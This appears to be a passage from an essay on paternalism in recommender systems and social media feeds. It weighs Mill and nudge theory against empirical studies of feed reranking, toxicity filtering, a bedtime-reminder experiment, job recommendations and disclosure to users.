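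Mill would seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there were no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge were merely risky, Mill would only warn him, unless he were a child, delirious, or in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevented him from reflecting. If an hour on a company's video feed has put a user in that state, the company should first stop causing it, rather than use it as a reason to decide for her.

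### Nudges and choice engines

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, imagine the director of a company cafeteria who learns that the order of the food affects what people take. She could arrange the food to make customers better off, to make them as obese as possible, or at random. Thaler and Sunstein call the first option paternalistic because they use the word for any policy meant to influence people's choices to make them better off, even if it interferes with nobody. They doubt anyone would prefer the other two.

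Such an arrangement is a nudge, a way of presenting a choice that predictably affects what people do but lets them easily do otherwise. Defaults are a powerful example. In one study that Thaler and Sunstein cite, initial enrolment in a retirement plan rose from 49% to 86% when staff joined automatically unless they opted out.

Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", so that designers don't impose their own tastes. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) says this standard is easiest to apply when people already have a clear goal. A satnav suggests a route to a destination the driver has chosen, so it is paternalistic only about means. The standard also works when people know they have a self-control problem. For example, Joan, a student, wants to drink less, and manages it after her university points out that four in five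 students drink twice a month or less.

The standard works less well when the nudge creates the preference. Suppose Mary will like whichever health plan her employer enrols her in, cheap or expensive. The standard then can't be used to choose between the plans, though it still rules out anything she would dislike afterwards. Sunstein thinks someone then has to look directly at her welfare, or at what informed people pick when they choose actively. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, argues more broadly that the standard relies on "purified" preferences, while behavioural economics has found that people have no stable ranking of their options to purify. Cases like Mary's may be common with feeds, because a feed can change what its users like.

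Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, proposes "choice engines" that ask people about their situation and preferences and then recommend what to choose. They are meant to make up for missing information and to reduce "internalities", the harm that people do to their future selves. His longer essay *Brave New World?* (2024) argues that such help should be personal. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people who have them, so they may mostly change the diets of those who need no help and make the others feel ashamed. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have a similar flaw, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. A choice engine could direct its help only to people who would benefit.

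Sunstein distinguishes degrees of paternalism in such systems. A system that only lists suitable options need not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one shows an "are you sure?" prompt or requires extra clicks, and a highly paternalistic one forbids the other options or makes them extremely hard to reach. He favours considerable freedom of choice, and warns that companies could use these systems to exploit people's biases instead of correcting them.

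### Is any ranking neutral?

Defenders of nudging argue that a company that refuses to steer users towards what is good for them will still steer them somewhere. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that "No website lacks a design." Showing the newest posts first favours people who post often, and showing posts in random order favours whatever is most plentiful. Mills (2024) treats Facebook's ranking as a nudge because, according to figures from 2015, it picked about 300 posts a day for each user out of about 1,500.

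This shows that influence is unavoidable, but not that a company must steer users toward a goal it has chosen for them. A food app that sorts restaurants by distance affects what people eat, but it isn't paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, because nobody chose that order to improve users' health. A critic in Cato Unbound adds that presenting paternalism as inevitable is itself a form of framing, because it encourages people to ask only how to be paternalistic, and no longer whether to be.

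Thaler and Sunstein could reply that once a company knows how each ranking affects people, ignoring the effects is also a decision. If sorting by distance puts fried food first in most neighbourhoods, the company can't call the result an accident. That seems right, but the company may still have a good reason to keep the ranking, for example because hungry people want their food soon.

Mill objected to taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to get. But because a state has to tax something, he thought it should tax the goods people can best spare, alcohol above all. Similarly, a company has to put a feed in some order, so if a user has expressed no wish, it may as well choose an order that is good for her. If she has asked for fried chicken, the company still has to decide which restaurant to list first, and could start with one that uses less oil. But it can easily show her fried chicken,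 so it can't defend steering her away from it by saying that steering is inevitable.

For people who have expressed no wish, Thaler and Sunstein suggest using the arrangement that most would pick if asked, requiring everyone to choose, or using the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. A low opt-out rate is poor evidence of what people want from a feed, since they may leave a setting alone because they never found it.

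### Four arguments against overriding people

One argument against overriding what a user says she wants is that the system has too little information. A food app may have a record that she has ordered pizza forty times and rated it badly the next morning, but not that her sister's children are coming to dinner. Sunstein replies that a system with data about the individual need not rely on crude assumptions about people in general. Like Mill's tailor, it can fit its recommendations to her, and it may detect habits she has missed. This is a good reply when the system's goal is also hers. But more data about her habits won't show how much she values a pleasant evening compared with losing weight.

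A second worry is that the company profits from its own judgement. If the app hides takeaways and offers its own meal kits instead, it may be doing so for profit rather than for her health. Mill saw force in the argument for restraining advisers who "cannot possibly be impartial", such as the keepers of gambling-houses, though he left open whether it justified punishing them. A company can reply that it also profits when it follows clicks, so the worry is no reason to prefer clicks to its judgement. It can add that some overrides cost it money, as when an app turns away an order on which it would have earned a commission. Both points are fair, but they don't remove the worry when the override is the more profitable option. Mill thought the state was justified in requiring guarantees from drink sellers because they had an interest in excess. A company that profits from its overrides could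 offer a guarantee by letting outsiders check whether they help users.

Kantians object that overriding a competent adult's decision insults her even when it benefits her, because it treats her as a means to her own good instead of as someone entitled to decide. One reply is that people would agree to some interference in advance. Dworkin suggests that we might all accept short interventions to prevent suicide, because we know we are subject to depression, or laws that make us wear seat belts, because we know we give too little weight to the future. In Sunstein's informal survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had some problem with self-control. But admitting to a problem isn't the same as asking for a particular remedy, and an app doesn't have to guess which remedies its users would accept, because it can ask each of them. The Kantian objection is strongest against hidden overrides, because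 they also deceive the user.

The last argument is that people who don't make their own choices get worse at choosing. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, holds that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity. Brendan McCord replies in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that they are most dangerous when they work well. Someone who lets an engine choose her car may get a better car, but she hasn't had to work out what she cares about. If she relies on such engines for ten years, she can still reject their advice but may no longer be able to judge when she should. McCord imagines a system "right often enough that overriding it starts to feel like pride". As early evidence, he cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT did 48% better on practice work and 17% worse in exams taken without it. The study tested schoolwork, so it supports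 a claim about everyday choices only indirectly.

Sunstein (2014) argues in *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism* that it is also paternalistic to make people choose, for the sake of their own development, when they would rather not. Someone who lets a recommender system pick her car may have more energy for decisions she cares about. This is a good defence of systems that people ask to decide for them, but it doesn't justify overriding a stated wish, because a user who asks for fried chicken has already chosen.

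### Hiding the dieter's takeaway

Suppose a user told a food app in spring that she wanted to lose weight, and when she searches for fried chicken tonight, the app leaves out every restaurant that sells it. She never asked it to hide anything, though the company may think it is following her deeper wish, as when the video app shows the nurse cooking videos instead of quarrels. One of Sunstein's examples is Meredith, who wants to lose weight without giving up the foods she enjoys. She is glad when restaurants start to print calories on their menus, because she can then decide when a dish is worth it. The dieter may also prefer having that information and deciding for herself.

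The app could also be right about most dieters and still do harm by hiding the chicken. Imagine 100 such searches. In 70 of them, the user would regret the meal, and hiding it would do her 1 point of good. In the other 30, the user has planned for the meal or has guests, and hiding it would do her 3 points of harm. The app could instead ask, "You said you wanted to eat lighter. Still want this?" Suppose the question does each user 0.1 points of harm by annoying her, and changes the minds of half the users who would have regretted the meal.

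| What the app does | 70 who would regret it | 30 who would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the chicken | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks first | 35 − 7 = 28 | −3 | 25 |
| Hides the chicken | 70 | −90 | −20 |

With these numbers, more than about 83% of users would have to regret the meal for hiding the chicken restaurants to be better than asking. Asking also leaves the decision to the user and deceives nobody, while hiding the restaurants may lead the user to conclude that they are all closed.

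The judgement changes if she set a rule herself, such as "no takeaways on weeknights, even if I ask". The app then has her consent to hide them. She should still be able to cancel the rule, perhaps with a day's notice. Mill thought people should generally keep their agreements, but that nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom can't require that someone be free to give up freedom. A takeaway rule is far less serious, but one she could never cancel would have a little of the same problem.

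### Adding opposing views to a news feed

Exposure diversity is the variety of what people see, rather than of what is available to them. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025) cites Helberger and colleagues (2018) for the concern that personalisation limits people's exposure to different perspectives. Proposed remedies include adding other viewpoints, recommending new but relevant items, and picking some items at random. *Beyond Algorethics* also reports Djeffal and colleagues' argument that users should be able to adjust these settings and choose between recommendation models.

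Suppose a reader asks for news only from left-wing papers, and the company makes every tenth article in her feed conservative. Whether this is paternalistic depends on the company's reason. It is paternalistic if the company does it because it thinks she will be better informed. This is paternalism about means if she wants to understand an election, and about ends if she only wants to enjoy agreeing with people. If she had asked for a balanced feed and merely clicked on left-wing articles, the company would be doing as she asked.

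The company could also say that she votes, and that voters who never hear the other side make worse decisions for everyone. Mill's principle supports this defence less than it supports protecting the doctor. He thought society could tolerate conduct that breaks no specific duty and does no perceptible harm to any particular person, and one reader's narrow choice of news fits that description. Mill did value the clash of opinions, but he used it to argue against silencing speakers rather than for making people listen.

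Defenders of diversity can answer that tiny effects add up across millions of readers, and that a reader can scroll past an extra article and still find the ones she asked for. Adding an article is therefore a much milder step than hiding the chicken. The defence also depends on the extra articles making readers better citizens, which field experiments can test. An insulting article from the other side might make them worse ones. And if the company lets readers turn the extra articles off, those it thinks need them most may be the first to do so. A company can accept that more easily if it is acting for the reader's own good than if it is acting for the sake of democracy.

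### Recommending only when it is likely to help

Uğurel and Yabe propose that a system should abstain when its suggestion may not help, and they offer two tests designed for leisure trips. Both tests use a trip's net utility, U, which is the enjoyment it brings minus the time, money and effort of getting there.

- Positive utility probability: recommend a trip only if the chance that it is worth the journey is at least some threshold α, so that P(U ≥ 0) ≥ α.
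- Regret minimisation: recommend a trip only if its expected shortfall from the best available option is at most some tolerance ε, so that E(U of best option − U) ≤ ε.

Suppose the system estimates that a user would gain 5 points of enjoyment from a restaurant across town but lose 4 on the journey, for a net gain of 1. If its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the chance that the trip is worth making is about 69%, so the restaurant passes the first test with a threshold of 60%. But a café round the corner would bring 4 points of enjoyment with a loss of only 1, for a net gain of 3. The restaurant's net gain is 2 points lower than the café's, so it fails the second test if the tolerance is 1. If several places pass the test in use, the system recommends the one its usual ranking puts highest. If none passes, it leaves the user to choose.

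Uğurel and Yabe tried the tests on 250 simulated people in a simulated city. A simulation can show what each person would have done without the recommendation, which a real company can't observe. The system learned for 59 days, and the results are from day 60.

| System | Average net utility | Trips with negative utility | People worse off than by their own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | n/a |
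| Ordinary | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| First test (α = 0.6) | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Second test (ε = 0.94) | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The ordinary system left nearly as many people worse off as better off (43.8%). Each test closed about half the gap in average utility between that system and one with perfect knowledge of people's preferences, and cut the share of people left worse off by about a fifth. The system withheld its recommendation 62% of the time under the first test and 45% under the second. With a threshold of 90% or more, the first test blocked every recommendation, including good ones.

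The people, their tastes and the city were invented, and everyone travelled by car. The ordinary system took little account of what a journey would cost each person, so a system that did had an obvious advantage. A real system would need good estimates of these costs and of people's preferences, which companies may not have.

The tests are for suggestions that nobody asked for, but the second can be adapted to overrides by treating "holding back" as giving the user what she requested, and comparing the app's substitute with that. With a tolerance of zero, the app could replace the fried chicken only if the substitute was expected to be at least as good for her. The first test would be too weak, because a salad can be worth having and still be worse for her than the chicken.

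### When both sides could accept an override

Defenders of nudging such as Sunstein and critics such as McCord could probably both accept an override that meets four conditions:

- It serves a goal that the user has stated herself. The company may suggest a better route but may not change the destination.
- The company has evidence that people like her, and not just users on average, tend to regret getting what they asked for. When it is unsure, it does as she asked.
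- She can see that the app has put something else first, what she asked for is still one tap away, and she can turn the feature off for good. The company would also be willing to explain the practice publicly.
- The company earns no more from the override than it would from her request, or someone independent has checked that the override helps her.

An override that meets all four conditions comes close to having the user's consent, which is largely why a critic could accept it. The conditions do not settle what to do about serious danger. Suppose someone asks a health app for a plan to live on nothing but water for three weeks. Both sides could accept the app first warning her of the danger and asking whether she understands it, as Mill would have warned the man at the bridge. If she understands and asks again, a soft paternalist would let her have the plan, but a hard paternalist might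 still refuse.

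## What happened when feeds were reordered for the user's or society's good?

A company that adds opposing views to a reader's feed to help democracy needs evidence that this works. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this idea and several others on people's real feeds during the 2024 American presidential election. They wanted to know whether a different ranking could reduce affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about supporters of their own party and supporters of the other.

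### Five rankings against political hostility

Three of the five rankings won a competition judged by a panel of academics, and the research team chose the other two. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts Facebook, Reddit and X were about to show them and sent the text to the researchers' server. The server reordered the posts, and under some rankings it also removed or added posts. The control group's posts were also sent to the server and came back unchanged after the same delay, so a slower feed could not explain any difference between the groups.

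| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals take typically conservative views, or the reverse | No significant change |
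| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | No significant change |
| Add News | Added news on topics that suited the user, from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 SD |
| All five together | | −0.027 SD |

The experiment ran for six months, and the analysis covers 9,386 people. The polarisation index combines people's comfort with having friends from each party and their warmth towards each party's supporters, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. On the warmth scale, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 points. Polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth. But a change of 0.027 standard deviations would move a typical participant only from the 50th percentile of polarisation to the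 49th.

Part of the change came from participants feeling cooler towards their own side, which is not what defenders of diverse feeds hope for. But participants also felt warmer towards the other side, and their general trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

Even this small effect is not certain. Stray and colleagues had named ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings had changed none of them, and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. However, all five rankings moved the polarisation index in the same direction. Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered the final survey. People left the different groups at similar rates, so dropout probably did not bias the comparison, but those who stayed may be unusually tolerant of changes to their feeds.

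An earlier experiment found something similar, which makes this result more believable. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, started from the idea that feeds polarise people by showing them particular kinds of hostile content. They used a language model to find such posts and a browser extension to move them down in people's feeds on X. The sample was 1,256 American users, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. After ten days, the gap in warmth had shrunk by 2.1 points.

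Earlier large experiments on Facebook and Instagram removed reshared posts or political advertisements, showed less content from like-minded sources, or restored a chronological feed. None of these changes measurably reduced polarisation. The contrast suggests that polarisation depends on how posts portray the other side, rather than on how many posts from each side people see or in what order. Add News doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since it added articles without removing hostile posts.

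Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking itself, partly because their extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who become less hostile would also share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists might write more constructively if that brought them readers. All this is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. Creators might also learn to write posts that the software rates as constructive but that aren't. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own account, suggests that the effects could compound, but six months of the new rankings did not change feelings more than ten days did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different rankings and platforms, so this is only a weak reason to doubt that the effects compound.

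### Good for society, slightly worse for the user

The new rankings did not measurably improve participants' well-being and made the platforms slightly less pleasant to use. Stray and colleagues asked whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, come across something that affected them badly, or seen something they considered bad for the world. An index of their answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations.

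Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarisation, but it also lowered the experience index by 0.068 SD. Its designers meant it to make people better informed, yet participants became no better at telling real recent headlines from false ones. A company could therefore defend Add News as a small service to democracy, but this experiment provides no evidence that it is good for the reader. Whether the effect on polarisation justifies the worse experience is a value judgement. Both effects are in standard deviations, but subtracting one from the other wouldn't settle the question, because a worse fortnight on Facebook and a warmer view of Republicans are different kinds of outcome.

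Participants shown the new feeds spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. According to the paper's subtitle, the feeds reduce polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", but Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. The team does not know why X was different. Stafford speculates that its usual feed had become so infuriating that participants found the new ones a relief. If so, a platform can make its feed worse for users without gaining more of their time. The changes were only a few seconds a day, small enough for a company to accept.

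The interests of society and users don't always have to conflict. The ranking that moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation about as much as Add News did, without significantly lowering the experience index. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. William Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and the third reduced the reach of the most extreme accounts, which engagement ranking tends to amplify, without evaluating the content of posts.

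After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than those with the chronological feed. They also overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party. The feed that gave less prominence to extreme accounts contained less toxic content and less political content than the engagement feed, and its users said they enjoyed the platform more. According to Northwestern University (2026), people also had a good experience with the chronological feed.

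Brady and colleagues also found that hardly anyone in the study reacted to the hostile posts, even in the engagement feed, which showed more of them. A small group of very active users produces most of these posts and most of the reactions to them. When a system treats those reactions as a sign of what people like, it gives everyone else a feed that suits the small group. This may be why a less divisive feed could also be more enjoyable, though Bluesky's users in 2024 may not resemble those of larger platforms.

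### When people prefer the feed that misleads them

Enjoyment is a poor guide if a feed is meant to inform people. In an experiment that the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes, Jason Burton and colleagues first asked 500 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, to vote on 72 short posts. The posts argued about six topics, including religion, the regulation of social media and forecasts about society. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on these topics, read feeds of three posts, and stated their beliefs again. The researchers chose the posts in one of five ways:

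- at random
- by the number of reactions of any kind
- by approval from the reader's own political side (a simple form of personalised engagement ranking)
- by approval from both liberals and conservatives
- by how much they were likely to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs.

People who read posts approved by their own side ended up with less accurate and more polarised beliefs than people in any other group, yet they rated these feeds as more insightful. Posts that both sides approved of brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. Posts chosen for accuracy led to better factual judgements than random posts or posts ranked by engagement.

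If a platform had asked these readers "Was this worth my time?" and ranked posts by their answers, it might well have picked the feed that misled them most. People can't easily notice that a persuasive post has made their beliefs less accurate, so the surveys would have shared a fault with the clicks they were meant to correct. How much this matters depends on what makes a recommendation good for someone. If knowledge is part of well-being, as some objective list theories hold, the readers were worse off however satisfied they felt. To conclude the same, a hedonist would need to show that their mistakes later made them unhappy.

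The experiment covered only three posts at one sitting, so it can't show whether such effects last or accumulate over years of scrolling. Ranking for accuracy also requires someone to know which beliefs are accurate. That is possible for a forecast once its date has passed, but much harder for arguments about religion.

### Why hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that removing hostile posts altogether was worse for the user, even if moving them down a feed does some good. The researchers recruited 1,394 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, and told them only that the study offered a chance to improve their experience of social media. A browser extension estimated what share of people would call each post or comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive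 someone out of a discussion.

Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. In the first two, the extension hid anything that at least a third of people would call toxic, and in one of these it also hid content that treated opponents as inferior or less than human. In the third group, it hid posts at random at about the same rate, and in the fourth it hid nothing. Toxic content made up about 8% of what the last two groups saw and almost none of what the first two saw.

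The main analysis covers the 664 people who used the extension and answered a survey six weeks later. Hiding toxic content raised an index of anxiety and depression symptoms by 0.15 SD. On the questionnaires doctors use for screening, scores rose by 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 1.0 out of 27 for depression. At the start, 31% of participants had at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression, and hiding toxic content raised that share by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect, so gaps in the feed alone did not cause the harm.

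Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that toxic posts also tell people what their friends and allies are arguing about. Losing them can leave someone feeling cut off. Several results fit this explanation:

- Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, more than any other outcome that might explain the harm.
- The effect on symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from personal acquaintances and fewer from public figures and organisations.
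- It was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics rather than friends.
- It was clear among Democrats and Republicans but close to zero among independents. Where a toxic political post clearly favoured one party, it was usually the user's own.

Suppose the nurse's friends are furious about a minister's plan for hospital pay, and one of them calls the minister a parasite. If the extension hides the post, she won't see the insult, but she may also not learn that her friends are angry about something that affects her.

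This explanation is less certain than the main result. The loneliness figure comes from only about 170 people, because the researchers added that question after the first wave of participants had taken the six-week survey. Including people who answered later reduces the figure to 0.21 SD. The researchers chose at random whose feeds would have posts hidden, but not who had more friends in their feeds or stronger political loyalties, so people with those traits may have reacted differently for other reasons.

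Two quirks of the extension don't seem to explain the harm. On Reddit, hiding a toxic comment also hid every reply beneath it, but the effect was smallest there. On Facebook, the extension replaced hidden comments with the words "Deleted comment", but the effect was about as large on X, where hidden posts left no trace. Participants whose posts were hidden were also no more likely than others to say that their experience had changed.

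The main result, that hiding toxic posts caused harm of about 0.15 SD, needs to be repeated in a larger sample. Its margin of error runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD, and small experiments that find a significant effect often overestimate its size. A harm of 0.15 SD would be more than twice the benefit that Allcott and colleagues found from leaving Facebook for six weeks. Stray and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found no change in well-being when they moved toxic posts down the feed. However, they asked users about good spirits and energy rather than symptoms, and users could still find the toxic posts by scrolling further.

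Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured only the effects on viewers, but much of the case for removing abuse rests on preventing harm to the people it targets and violence offline. Their estimate that hiding toxic content cost each viewer about $158 therefore can't be weighed against those benefits, which they did not measure, and they do not conclude that platforms should stop moderating. They also studied only computer users, over a period of weeks. Symptoms were still higher at the twelve-week survey, though the estimate was less certain.

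The result weakens the claim that removing toxic posts is good for the people who would have read them, but not the case for removing them to protect others. The experiment also doesn't show how people respond to a filter they choose themselves, since participants did not know what the extension did. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users click to see them, letting users set their own thresholds, or moderating posts by friends more lightly than posts by public figures. Nobody in the experiment tried these options, so they may also have unexpected effects.

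### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

In the toxicity experiment, the extension hid toxic posts, but the platforms kept supplying them at about the same rate. When a company changes its own ranking, the system also learns from how users respond. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a case in which this learning apparently defeated the purpose of the change.

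In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record friendly messages, most of them under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = usual score + b

The bonus b applied only to the reminder videos and ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. The campaign therefore changed at most one video per user, on a platform where people typically see about 400 a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder during the campaign, compared with 2% of the second.

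People stayed up instead of going to bed. In the group with the bonus, use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher and total use was 2.18% higher, averaged over all users, including the many who never received a reminder. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after it ended. People who never opened the app at night during the campaign showed no change, as one would expect if the reminders caused the increase.

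Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the system had rarely shown some users anything involving celebrities, so it had no evidence that they would watch it. The reminders accidentally supplied that evidence. When people watched a favourite actor tell them to go to sleep, the system inferred that they liked this kind of entertainment and kept offering it after the campaign ended. In the following weeks, games, anime and celebrity entertainment took up a larger share of feeds, and books and current affairs a smaller one.

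Another possibility is that the reminders advertised the celebrities, and users then looked for more. To test this, Luo and colleagues separate what the system recommended from how much of it users watched. The system recommended more of the kinds of video that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content, which suggests that it was learning. Users also watched a larger share of what it showed them in almost every category, whereas an advertisement for celebrities would probably raise interest mainly in related videos. Learning by the system is therefore a good explanation, but perhaps not a complete one. Games gained most, but rose only from about 3.9% to 4.1% of recommendations. Shifts this small seem unlikely to have raised night use by nearly 15% unless the feed also changed a good deal within each category.

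Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match between users and content. But longer viewing at three in the morning is weak evidence of that, because people are especially likely to watch for longer than they want to at that hour. The researchers did not measure sleep or ask users whether they were glad to have stayed up. The study does show that a company can't judge a well-meant change by its purpose or by the first few days of data. The company might also keep responses to such reminders out of its training data, so that the system doesn't learn from them what keeps people awake.

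### Jobs people like and jobs they can get

A recommender system is easier to design for the user's good when the user has a definite purpose. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, worked with the French public employment service, which recommends vacancies to job seekers. One of its existing systems used what people said they wanted in a job, and another predicted who would be hired.

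Bied and colleagues argue that a good recommendation depends on both. An application takes effort, and a rejection hurts. A wonderful job may not be worth applying for if there is almost no chance of getting it, and a job that is easy to get may be little better than going on looking. In a simplified version of their model, which leaves out the pain of rejection, the expected benefit of applying is:

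chance of being hired × gain if hired − cost of applying

Someone applies when this is positive. Since the gain also depends on tastes that the system can't see, it can only estimate how likely she is to apply. In the model, she becomes more likely to apply as the gain rises above the minimum that would make an application worthwhile, which is the cost divided by the chance of being hired. Suppose applying costs 1 point:

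| Job | Gain if hired | Chance of being hired | Gain above the minimum | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum director | 30 | 2% | 30 − 50 = −20 | 0 (she won't apply) |
| Shelf stacker | 2 | 80% | 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Archivist | 14 | 20% | 14 − 5 = 9 | 1.8 |
| School librarian | 10 | 40% | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | 3 |

A system that ranks jobs by what the job seeker would like recommends the museum. Ranking by her chances of being hired puts stacking shelves first, and ranking by how likely she is to apply puts the archive first. The best recommendation is the school library, where she can expect to gain the most. Predicted applications don't measure that gain, because an application shows only that she thinks a job is worth trying for.

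In a field experiment by Bied and colleagues, job seekers responded better to recommendations that combined their preferences with their chances of being hired than to recommendations based on either alone. The researchers then built two new systems, one that predicted applications and one that approximated the ranking of jobs by expected benefit. In a second experiment, both drew substantially more clicks and applications than the original systems.

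Because more clicks and applications don't prove that people were better off, Bied and colleagues used the experiments to estimate the benefit of each system's recommendations. By this measure, the system built to approximate expected benefit came close to the best possible ranking, and the one that predicted applications was only a little behind. So here too there is a gap between what people do and what is good for them, but it is fairly small.

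That result is more encouraging than those from social media, perhaps partly because of the behaviour involved. Like Shirali's extra click, an application takes deliberate effort, so it is better evidence of what someone wants than another minute of scrolling.

The estimate of benefit depends on a model that assumes people know their chances of being hired. The experiments also compared ways of recommending jobs and were not designed to show whether recommendations help more people find work. And what is best for one job seeker may not be best for all of them. If the service sent every suitable person in town to the same school library, each one's chance of being hired there would fall well below 40%, and some would do better to apply to the archive.

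## What should users be told about how their feed is chosen?

People who installed the browser extensions in these experiments knew they had joined a study. Facebook gave its users no such notice in January 2012, when it altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week to find out whether moods spread through posts. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

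Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. Each time users loaded the feed, the system left out some of their friends' positive posts for one group and some of the negative posts for another. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words and fewer negative ones.

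These effects are tiny, and most of the anger that followed was about consent. The researchers said users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. The journal later published an editorial expressing concern that the study may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

Facebook made some people's feeds gloomier to see whether their mood would suffer. Its defenders had a good argument. Companies change their rankings all the time, and if Facebook had given everyone the gloomier feed without testing it, few people would have noticed and nobody would have learned its effect. It seems odd to object more to a careful test than to an untested change. But users can reasonably expect a company to try changes it hopes will be improvements, and they had no reason to expect this experiment.

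### Four reasons to tell people

Someone who objects to Facebook's silence could be making any of four complaints, and each calls for a different kind of disclosure.

| Reason for disclosure | What the company should disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for the user's reasoning | What the ranking is for, why an item is there if she might rely on it, and any deliberate override | The user, while she is looking at the feed |
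| Valid consent | What the ranking is for, which signals it uses, and what kinds of experiment the company runs | Each user, before she agrees |
| Power to contest or leave | Why the system showed or demoted this item, and what would change the result | The user or creator affected, afterwards |
| Public accountability | Aims, signals, weights, rules for overrides, and results of experiments | The public in outline, regulators and researchers in detail |

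Users draw conclusions from what a feed shows them. If the nurse sees a video about sleeping pills at the top of her feed, she may assume that it is reliable, or at least popular. If it is there because viewers argue about it in the comments, the company could easily correct her assumption by telling her the main reason it was chosen, without giving her the ranking weights. Telling users about an override matters even more, because they also draw conclusions from what is missing, as when the dieter decides that the fried chicken restaurants are closed because none appear in his feed.

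Consent to a test counts only if people give it beforehand, and it covers only what they understood at the time. A company can't ask everyone before every small test, but it could say plainly at sign-up that it runs tests, let people opt out, and ask separately before any test it expects to make someone's feed worse. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi note in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* that the system gets worse at finding new recommendations if many people opt out.

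Someone who wants to complain needs details of her own case. A creator whose audience has halved can't mount a challenge without knowing whether the platform demoted her videos or viewers lost interest. In August 2026 X announced a tool that can show users whether its systems have limited the visibility of their account or posts, according to PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*. A viewer who is thinking of leaving needs to know how her feed differs from what she would get under another setting or on another service.

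### What a platform owes the public

Public accountability is the least obvious of these reasons, because it gives people who may never open the app a claim to an explanation. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that theirs is the main claim. He defines power as one party's ability to shape another's prospects, options and beliefs when the other can't do the same in return. The people who set a large platform's ranking weights have this sort of power over what millions read.

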